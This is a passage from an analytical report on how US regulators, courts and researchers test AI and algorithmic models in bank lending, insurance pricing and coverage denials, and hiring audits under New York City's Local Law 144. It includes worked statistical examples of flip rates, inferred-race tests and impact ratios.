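| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC later set one at $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | No set interval |
| Models from suppliers | Evidence from the developer, independent validation, a contingency plan | Understanding the model, monitoring, outcome analysis |
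| Generative and agentic AI | Predates generative AI | Excluded |

The guidance still covers conventional machine-learning credit scores, but not a language model that reads bank statements and recommends a refusal. Many lenders could end up combining the two. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's statements and passes an income figure to a conventional scoring model. On one run it counts a tax refund as salary, and on the next it doesn't. The guidance covers the scoring model, which works correctly, but not the language model that gave it two different incomes. A careful validator would ask where the income figure came from, but the guidance would not tell them how to test the language model that produced it.

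Even within its scope, SR 26-2 doesn't bind banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The version in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone" after "guidance", which leaves more room for criticism on other grounds. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that a footnote also preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

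*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticises the exclusion of generative AI. It accepts that rules designed for deterministic statistical models fitted language models badly, but objects to removing the framework without replacing it. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general are also unhappy with the federal approach and want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

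Sullivan & Cromwell read the exclusion as leaving general duties in force, because the guidance recommends that banks use their broader risk management practices to decide what controls such tools need. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must still address the risks. This is the better reading of the text, and the American Banker article largely concedes it by predicting that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI. But there is still a practical gap, because a general duty to manage risk does not specify how many times a bank should rerun a loan file or how many changed decisions are too many.

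Supervisors have since begun to fill this gap. By June they were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools they could use.

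The most detailed answer came on 4 November, in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and explicitly covers credit decisions. It sorts uses by what could go wrong, so it treats a simple program that can move money as potentially riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

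Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework under which a bank may adapt its validation to a system's "non-determinism", or run-to-run variation. The bank may also set monitoring thresholds that reflect how much variation it expects, and watch for rare failures that cause serious harm as well as for average performance. An examiner could use this to ask a bank for its flip rate. But the framework uses "may" and "could" throughout and creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC supervises only some US banks.

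In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The agencies are also consulting on how banks should manage their suppliers, which is relevant because most banks buy or rent their language models. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gives the public more time to comment.

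### One borrower and 1,500 answers

Garcia-Lorite and Merino, two risk specialists at Spanish financial companies, tested how a model classified the same borrower over repeated runs. They invented a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, and gave these facts and a set of rules to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Under the rules, a borrower with no missed payments was low risk if debt payments took less than 30% of income, medium risk between 30% and 50%, and high risk above 50%. This borrower's ratio is 40%, so the right answer is medium.

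They put the question in five ways:

1. Calculate the ratio, classify the borrower and answer only with the category.
2. Give the category, then explain it on the next line.
3. Classify the borrower, review the ratio and answer only with the category.
4. Classify the borrower, calculate the ratio, classify the risk and answer only with the category.
5. Give the ratio on one line and the category on the next.

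They ran each version 100 times at each of three temperatures (0.8, 1.3 and 2.0), for a total of 1,500 answers. The facts and the rules never changed, but the results depended strongly on the wording. In every error they observed, the model called the borrower high risk. Telling the model to review or clarify its answer was not enough to fix this and sometimes made it worse.

In some replies to the second version, the model wrote "High risk", worked out that the ratio was 40%, and then corrected itself to medium, probably because the prompt made it name the category before writing out any arithmetic. Every reply to this version ends with the correct answer, but software that reads only the first line would record these replies as errors. If a lender's software took the decision from the first line and the reason from the rest, it could refuse this borrower as high risk and send a letter saying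 the borrower was medium risk.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that the experiment is only an illustration. It used one borrower and one small model, and a lender would probably choose a lower temperature than any they tested. A sensible lender would not use a language model for this step, because three lines of ordinary code would apply these rules without error. But the result does show that a developer's choice of wording, which no applicant sees, can change a borrower's category.

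Garcia-Lorite and Merino charted the borrower results but did not calculate the distance between the distributions. They calculated that distance, and tested controls, on a second task that asked the model to name the best music album ever. At the lowest temperature, the model chose Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 45 of 50 runs. When an earlier message stated that the user disliked that album, the model never chose it, and the total variation distance from the original answers was 0.90. When the message stated that the user disliked Pink Floyd, the distance was smaller, at 0.72. At the two higher temperatures, the model still named the unwanted album in 2 of 50 runs.

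They then moved the statement into the same message as the question and ran the highest temperature 300 times, and the album no longer appeared. Similarly, a lender's instruction to ignore an applicant's nationality may work in one part of the prompt and fail in another, so the lender has to test it in the position it will have in the finished product. Stating a nationality also changed the album, with "I am American" shifting the answers by 0.54 at the lowest temperature. That may be reasonable for music, since tastes differ between countries, but a lender would need to investigate a similar shift on a loan file.

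### Steady decisions, unsteady explanations

A much larger study found more consistency than the borrower experiment might suggest. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (2025), Wang and Wang gave three OpenAI models the same finance and accounting tasks 50 times each and collected over 3.4 million outputs. The material included company reports, news articles and central bank statements. The models were almost perfectly consistent when they sorted texts into two categories or judged their tone, and less so on more complex tasks. They were also more consistent than human experts. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, cite the study for finding "substantial inconsistency", but Wang and Wang's own conclusion is more favourable.

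None of the material was a loan application, and the three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) are old. The pattern still matters for adverse action notices, because approving or refusing a loan is a choice between two categories, while the reasons for a refusal have to be written out. If the pattern carries over to lending, a lender could find that its decisions hardly ever change and wrongly conclude that its notices are reliable too.

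Wang and Wang also found that combining the answers from three to five runs made the results much more consistent. For example, if a model recommends approval in 80% of single runs, a majority vote over five independent runs will recommend it about 94% of the time. If approval is the wrong decision, voting therefore raises the error rate from 80% to about 94%. Voting also doesn't determine which of the five explanations the lender should put in a refusal letter.

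Lee and Park tried another control, which made models separate the facts in a case from their inferences and from emotional signals before deciding. In newer models, it reduced one measure of changed decisions from 38.5% to 6.9%. The cases were dilemmas for Korean students, and Lee and Park stress that they did not show that the more consistent decisions were better.

### Race on a mortgage file

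Irrelevant details create a separate legal problem when they include race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang created versions of 1,000 real US mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score. They asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. In the main test, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as white applicants. The gap was widest for applicants with low scores.

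An instruction to use no bias in the decision eliminated the difference in approvals and reduced the difference in interest rates. This remedy now looks fragile, because Karvonen and Marks reported in 2025 that similar instructions failed in simulated hiring once they added realistic details about the employer. The bias they found favoured Black and female candidates. The 2024 mortgage figures are out of date, since the models tested are several generations old. The test remains useful because a lender can repeat it, swapping the race on its own files, whenever its supplier changes the model.

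Changing an applicant's race tests for disparate treatment, where a lender treats people differently because of their race. Disparate impact, where a neutral criterion disadvantages one group much more than others without sufficient business need, is harder to see. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still have a disparate impact, so a tester has to compare outcomes across whole groups of applicants.

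Federal rules no longer encourage lenders to do that. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 through an "effects test" (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The CFPB removed the test in a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*), after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). It had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

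A lender that drops its group comparisons still takes a risk. Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws (Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). On 27 May two nonprofits and two fair lending consultancies sued to overturn the new rule, arguing that it is arbitrary and exceeds the bureau's authority (Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The consultancies have a commercial interest in such tests. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

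### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, an online student lender that used an algorithmic model to help decide on loans. She alleged that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and its adverse action notices allegedly did not always give accurate reasons. No court ruled on these claims.

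Campbell's case relied on the state's general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it did not need an AI law. The settlement required Earnest to set up written policies for its models, test them for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. This requirement applied only to Earnest and came after the alleged harm. SR 11-7 would have done little to prevent it, because the guidance was written for banks and Earnest is not a bank.

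A model that used the college default rate could give the same answer on every run and after any rewording, and still disadvantage the same groups. Testing for stability would not reveal this, so testers would need to compare outcomes between groups.

If the attorney general brought the case today, the CFPB's new rule would weaken the federal part of the disparate-impact claim. The state-law claims would not depend on that rule. The complaint about inaccurate notices would not either, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to online lenders as well as banks.

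## Insurance: pricing tests and coverage denials

Massachusetts made one lender compare outcomes between groups after the alleged harm. In 2021, Colorado decided to require insurers to make such comparisons routinely. The state has since adopted rules on how insurers manage their models, but by June 2026 it had not adopted the test for comparing outcomes.

Insurers use AI to help decide whether to accept an applicant and what to charge them. They also use it to help decide whether to pay for a policyholder's treatment or claim. A pricing mistake usually costs the customer money, but a mistaken denial of coverage can end a patient's care within days.

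### Colorado's law on outside data

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* bans insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. It applies to everything from marketing and pricing to claims, but exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies. Its testing provisions cover external consumer data and any model that uses it. Such data supplements traditional underwriting and includes credit scores, shopping habits, social media activity and home ownership.

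Under the Act, an insurer's use of data is unfair if the data correlate with a protected characteristic, the use disproportionately disadvantages the group with that characteristic, and the disadvantage exceeds what the insurer's losses and costs would reasonably explain. Suppose a car insurer's use of credit scores makes one such group pay 12% more on average. If that group's claims also cost 12% more, the price difference is probably lawful. If they cost only 4% more, much of the difference lacks that justification.

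The Act required the state's insurance commissioner to adopt rules, one type of insurance at a time, on how insurers can show they have tested for this. It also keeps the records insurers submit to the regulator out of private lawsuits, so insurers have less reason to fear what a test might find.

The main rule in force is the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). It has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025. An insurer that uses external data must have board oversight, keep an inventory of its models with version control, explain material changes and monitor for drift. It remains responsible for models it buys from suppliers. Each year an officer signs a compliance report of at most ten pages. An insurer that can't confirm that it complies submits a plan to correct the problems instead.

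The regulation also requires insurers to describe the numerical tests they ran "pursuant to requirements established by the Division". Those requirements don't exist yet, and ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the regulator has therefore waived the description. The original waiver, issued in October 2024, covered only life insurers, but the version reissued in June 2026 also covers car and health insurers. Colorado insurers must have a process for testing, but no rule specifies which test to run or what result counts as a failure.

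### How the draft test would have worked

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a test for life insurance in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim but commented on the design. Life insurers later offered their own version, which is linked in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Neither version has become a rule, but the 2023 draft is still worth examining because it is unusually specific.

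Insurers generally don't know their applicants' race, and the Act doesn't require them to ask. The draft would have had them estimate it from first name, surname and neighbourhood, using a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). Suppose that among people with the applicant's surname, there are two Black people for every three white people. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people, the odds become 4 to 3. If a Black resident of the state is also three times as likely as a white resident to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 12 to 3, or an 80% chance that the applicant is Black. (The full method also considers other groups.) Multiplying the odds like this assumes that, within each race, first names, surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated, which is only roughly true.

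The insurer would then compare approval rates using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. It could control for age, sex, tobacco use, type of policy and amount of cover. If Black, Hispanic or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants had a different approval rate from white applicants, with a p-value below 0.05, the insurer would check the size of the gap. The test would end if the gap was under five percentage points. The insurer would use a second regression to test premiums in the same way, with a threshold of 5%.

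If the gap were any larger, the insurer would look for the cause by fitting one model of its decisions without race and another with race, then comparing the weight each model gave to each piece of external data. If the weight on credit scores fell from 0.50 to 0.42 once race was included, this would suggest that credit scores had partly been standing in for race, and the insurer would have to fix the problem.

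The last step is seriously flawed because the draft treats any difference in the weights as proof of unfair discrimination, and adding a related variable to a regression almost always moves the other weights a little. Even a fall from 0.500 to 0.499 would count. The step also includes no check of whether credit scores predict deaths, although the Act's definition allows for differences that losses explain. A workable rule would need a minimum size for the change and a comparison with claims.

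### A gap that inferred race can hide

Suppose 8,000 white people and 2,000 Black people apply for life insurance, and the insurer approves 90% of the white applicants and 83% of the Black applicants. The true gap is seven percentage points, which is enough to require a search for a cause. Now suppose the method mislabels 500 white applicants as Black and 500 Black applicants as white, and that the mislabelled applicants of each race are approved at the same rate as other applicants of that race.

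| Estimated race | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,500 | 500 | 1,695 | 84.8% |
| White | 500 | 7,500 | 7,165 | 89.6% |

The measured gap is 4.8 points, so the insurer could stop. Mixing the groups makes their averages more alike, and at this error rate the true gap would have to reach about 7.3 points before the measured one reached five. (The four-fifths comparison common in hiring, which divides one rate by the other, would not flag these figures either.)

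The error can also go the other way, because the method does not mislabel people at random. Black applicants whom it labels white tend to live in mostly white areas, and may have higher incomes and better credit than other Black applicants. Suppose the insurer approves 90% of these mislabelled Black applicants and 80% of the white applicants labelled Black, while the overall approval rate for each race stays the same. The measured gap is then 10.1 points. The same true gap could produce either result, so an insurer would need to check the labels against a sample of applicants who had volunteered their race.

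A small insurer could also pass the test because it has too few applicants. With 50 Black and 200 white applicants, approval rates of 82% and 90% would not differ significantly, even if every applicant's race were labelled correctly. A large insurer could pass because the draft adds each year's applications to all the earlier ones, so old results dilute a new problem. If the gap was two points for three years and a new model version then raised it to ten, four years of equal size would average four points, below the threshold. Testing each version separately would avoid this, and insurers already have to track versions in their inventories.

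Even a perfect version of this test would miss instability that affects every group equally, which the duty of care in Colorado's repealed AI Act also did not cover.

### What the commissioners ask

Elsewhere in the United States, insurers mostly face general expectations. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin states that existing laws on unfair practices already apply to decisions made with AI. Insurers are expected to have a written programme for managing their use of AI and are encouraged to test for errors and bias, but the bulletin sets no threshold that test results must meet.

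Since March 2026, twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, have been trying out a set of questions to help commissioners check how insurers use AI. It was first named the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that it is neither a certification nor a new law. Some states used it in scheduled examinations and others as a separate questionnaire. Most states chose between one and ten insurers, according to NAIC (2026). Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned companies that taking part could be mandatory, depending on the state.

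The August draft, in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts:

- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems by task, and separates generative and agentic models from older statistical ones.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's programme for managing AI, including who tests suppliers' systems and how.
- Exhibit C asks about each high-risk model, including its version, its limitations, how the insurer validated it and when it last tested it.
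- Exhibit D lists the data each model uses, from driving behaviour to voice analysis.

An examiner could learn a good deal from Exhibit C. For example, they could easily spot a model that went into use in March but was last tested in January, before the supplier released a new version. But the insurer sets its own criteria for high risk, and it is asked to "discuss" its testing, so it could answer without giving any error rates. The draft also defines drift as a decline caused by changes in the data, so a supplier replacing the model would not count. None of the questions covers how often the same claim gets a different answer.

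The pilot's published results so far concern its questions. After hearing from states and companies, the drafters made the request for a full list of models explicit and added questions about explaining a model's decisions and overseeing suppliers. They have not published how many insurers could produce adequate tests. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticised the project before it began. The plan was to consider a final version at the association's autumn meeting.

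Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the commissioners in August that insurers' most consistent answer about controls is that there is a human in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation, with little documentation. He suggested that examiners make two simple requests that are hard to satisfy with a policy document: one for an example in which a person changed or stopped a result, and one for evidence that the company tests again when a supplier updates its model.

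Individual states may go further. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) describes a proposal that would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI. California's insurance department is still gathering information from insurers and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

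### nH Predict

The best-known dispute over AI and coverage concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home, by comparing them with past patients. UnitedHealth used it for customers of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare (the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65).

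In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used an AI tool's estimates of how long patients would stay in care to override doctors and cut off payment, that it pressed staff to keep stays close to those estimates, and that it knew the tool was wrong about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies this and says that the tool only helps to plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

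In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The policy documents had told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and the families argue that a machine made them instead. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. The surviving claims depend largely on who or what made the decisions, so the court could decide them without measuring the tool's accuracy.

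A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024, based on company records, that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase doesn't show that the additional refusals were wrong or that the nH Predict algorithm caused them.

### What reversals on appeal can show

The 90% figure in the lawsuit is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

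Insurers are right that the reversal rate does not measure a tool's overall error. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help. They often send records that the insurer had not seen, so a reversal may mean only that the first request was incomplete. The rate also leaves out approvals, including any that the tool got wrong. Some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or die before they can, so the absence of an appeal does not show that a refusal was right.

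Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole depend heavily on the method used. The health policy research organisation KFF counted 3.2 million refusals of prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of treatment, in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals and won at least partly in 81.7% of the appeals, so just under 10% of all refusals were at least partly reversed. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department used the better method of having experts review a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. About 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

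This supports the insurers' statistical point, but an error rate of 13%, though far below 82%, would still mean that about one refusal in eight was for care the plan should have covered. The sample predates today's models and does not separate out the decisions that software influenced, so it can't settle the argument about nH Predict.

An insurer could measure its own tool's error rate among refusals by drawing 300 at random and giving the files to clinicians who don't know the tool's estimate of the patient's stay. If they judged 39 refusals to be wrong, the error rate would be 13%, with a margin of about four points either way. A matching sample of refusals made without the tool would show whether the tool raised or lowered the error rate, as long as the patients were similar. Testers could also reword the nursing notes, or list the same diagnoses in another order, and see whether the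 estimated stay changes.

Appeals are still useful as a warning sign. If the reversal rate rose from 60% to 80% in the month after an update, while the number of people appealing stayed about the same, the insurer would have good reason to review case files immediately.

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. If a doctor doesn't request authorisation in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays. The software may support an approval, but only a licensed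 clinician may issue a refusal.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care. Critics object that this rewards refusals. Medicare replies that it adjusts the payments for quality and audits the companies' decisions. The audits matter more than the adjustment if Medicare picks the cases at random, because a company's own refusal counts are easy to misread.

Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Suppose a company refuses 250 of its first 1,000 requests, doctors resubmit 150 of those with more records, and the company approves 120. It could report a refusal rate of 25%, counting first decisions, or 13%, counting final ones. Neither rate would measure how many patients waited needlessly or how many of the 130 still refused should have had the treatment. The Colorado Division of Insurance describes a 2024 law that now makes health insurers post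 their counts of approvals and refusals online. These counts make companies easier to compare, but they have the same problem, and a low refusal rate may only mean that the requests were easy to approve.

### Laws that make a clinician decide

Several states have responded to fears of automatic refusals of care by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making, "wholly or partly", an adverse decision on medical necessity. Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity since July 2026. Colorado's regulation makes a health professional acting for the insurer "ultimately responsible" for decisions to refuse or modify care.

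Colorado's rule applies only when external consumer data, or a model that uses such data, informs the decision, and for health insurers, external data does not include medical records. The rule therefore seems not to cover a model used to refuse treatment based only on the patient's chart. State laws of this kind generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans, which were the subject of the nH Predict lawsuit. Federal rules for those plans require a doctor or other suitable professional to review any refusal made on medical grounds. Medicare also told insurers in 2024 that an algorithm's predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care.

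California's law, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring tests. It allows only a licensed professional to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity, and it requires health insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically to maximise "accuracy and reliability". An insurer could try to meet the review requirement by counting reversals on appeal or by having clinicians check a random sample of refusals, and the statute doesn't specify which.

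## Hiring tools: New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has compared its results by sex and race within the past year. The city prescribes how to calculate this comparison, while California leaves that kind of calculation to its health insurers. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

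### Tools, auditors and publication

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank, tag or recommend candidates for a job or promotion, provided that it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore doesn't apply when a score counts for 40% of a decision and a recruiter's reading of the CV for 60%, though Colorado's new general law might well cover the same score. New York's law does apply to a tool that decides by itself which CVs the recruiter reads, because screening counts as an employment decision.

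The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but only the employer is responsible if no audit is done, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

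The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool.

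### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

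Under the four-fifths benchmark used in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. Investigators also consider whether the gap is statistically significant. With 100 applicants of each sex, the gap in the example is 2.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 of each and the same rates, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors, and chance would be quite a plausible explanation.

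Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The city's rule includes an invented audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although it might breach other discrimination laws. (The figure is based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median.)

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so the audit can miss differences among the top scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply and half of each score above the median, for a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, it could still interview 14% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

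### What a good ratio can hide

A tool that picks 40% of each group for interviews at random, regardless of their ability to do the job, would also score about 1.0. If the employer ran the same applications again, about 48% of the applicants would get a different result (2 × 0.4 × 0.6).

The audit would miss this because it normally uses historical data on how the tool treated past applicants. An auditor can calculate the required figures without submitting any CVs to the tool. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor could resubmit old applications and report the flip rate, but the rules don't require it. Because the audit is yearly, if a vendor replaces its model a week afterwards, the employer can still rely on the old results for another 51 weeks.

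Another problem is that pooling data can hide disparities within one kind of job. The city lets an audit combine records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If each group sends 100 applications for each kind of job, both groups have an overall rate of 45%, so the ratio is 1.0. For the finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6.

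A tool's overall ratio can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold commonly used to flag adverse impact. But of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, even after correction for multiple tests. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the positions with adverse impact. The researchers recommend calculating the ratio for each position, which the city's guidance does not require.

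Most applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers could not tell whether the games predicted job performance. Adverse impact can be lawful if the selection method is sufficiently job-related, so these figures justify investigation but don't prove illegal discrimination.

The same study shows a drawback of stability. The pymetrics models gave the same score whenever they received the same game results, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A random tool would have given them a new chance each time. Consistency is valuable when the tool is right, but when many employers use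 the same vendor, the same mistake can lead several of them to reject the same applicant.

### Language models that read CVs

Language models can also be influenced by irrelevant details. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, every model favoured the female names overall. Most also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

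An impact ratio could detect the preference for female names but not the preference for the first CV. If the order is random, men and women come first equally often, so the order effect cancels out between the groups, though it still decides individual cases. A tester could detect it by submitting each pair in both orders and checking whether the choice changes more often than when the same order is repeated. When the models Rozado tested rated CVs one at a time, the difference between the sexes was negligible. Scoring CVs separately also removes the order effect, so employers have good reason to do it, but they would still have to test how much the scores vary between runs.

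In hiring simulations, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models could also infer race from details such as the applicant's college, so deleting names may not be enough.

A 12-point gap can pass or fail the benchmark, depending on how selective the employer is. Interview rates of 80% and 68% give a ratio of 0.85, while rates of 30% and 18% give 0.6. An employer that audits a lenient first screen could therefore get a passing ratio from a model that would fail on a stricter screen. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their figures may not apply to current products.

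### Who complies

Few employers appear to post audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because they may have used no such tool or decided that theirs did not "substantially assist" a decision, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, since an employer with a bad result has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

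The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one potential violation. The comptroller's auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

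These reviews looked at paperwork and enforcement, so they don't show how many of the tools were biased or unstable.

### Employers' objections

Employers have a fair complaint about small samples. Suppose a tool selects men and women at the same underlying rate of 40%, and an auditor has records for 50 of each. Chance alone would push one group's ratio below 0.8 in about one in three audits. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen. The city lets auditors use test data when there are too few historical records, and leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. But it sets no standard for statistical significance or for how to build the test data.

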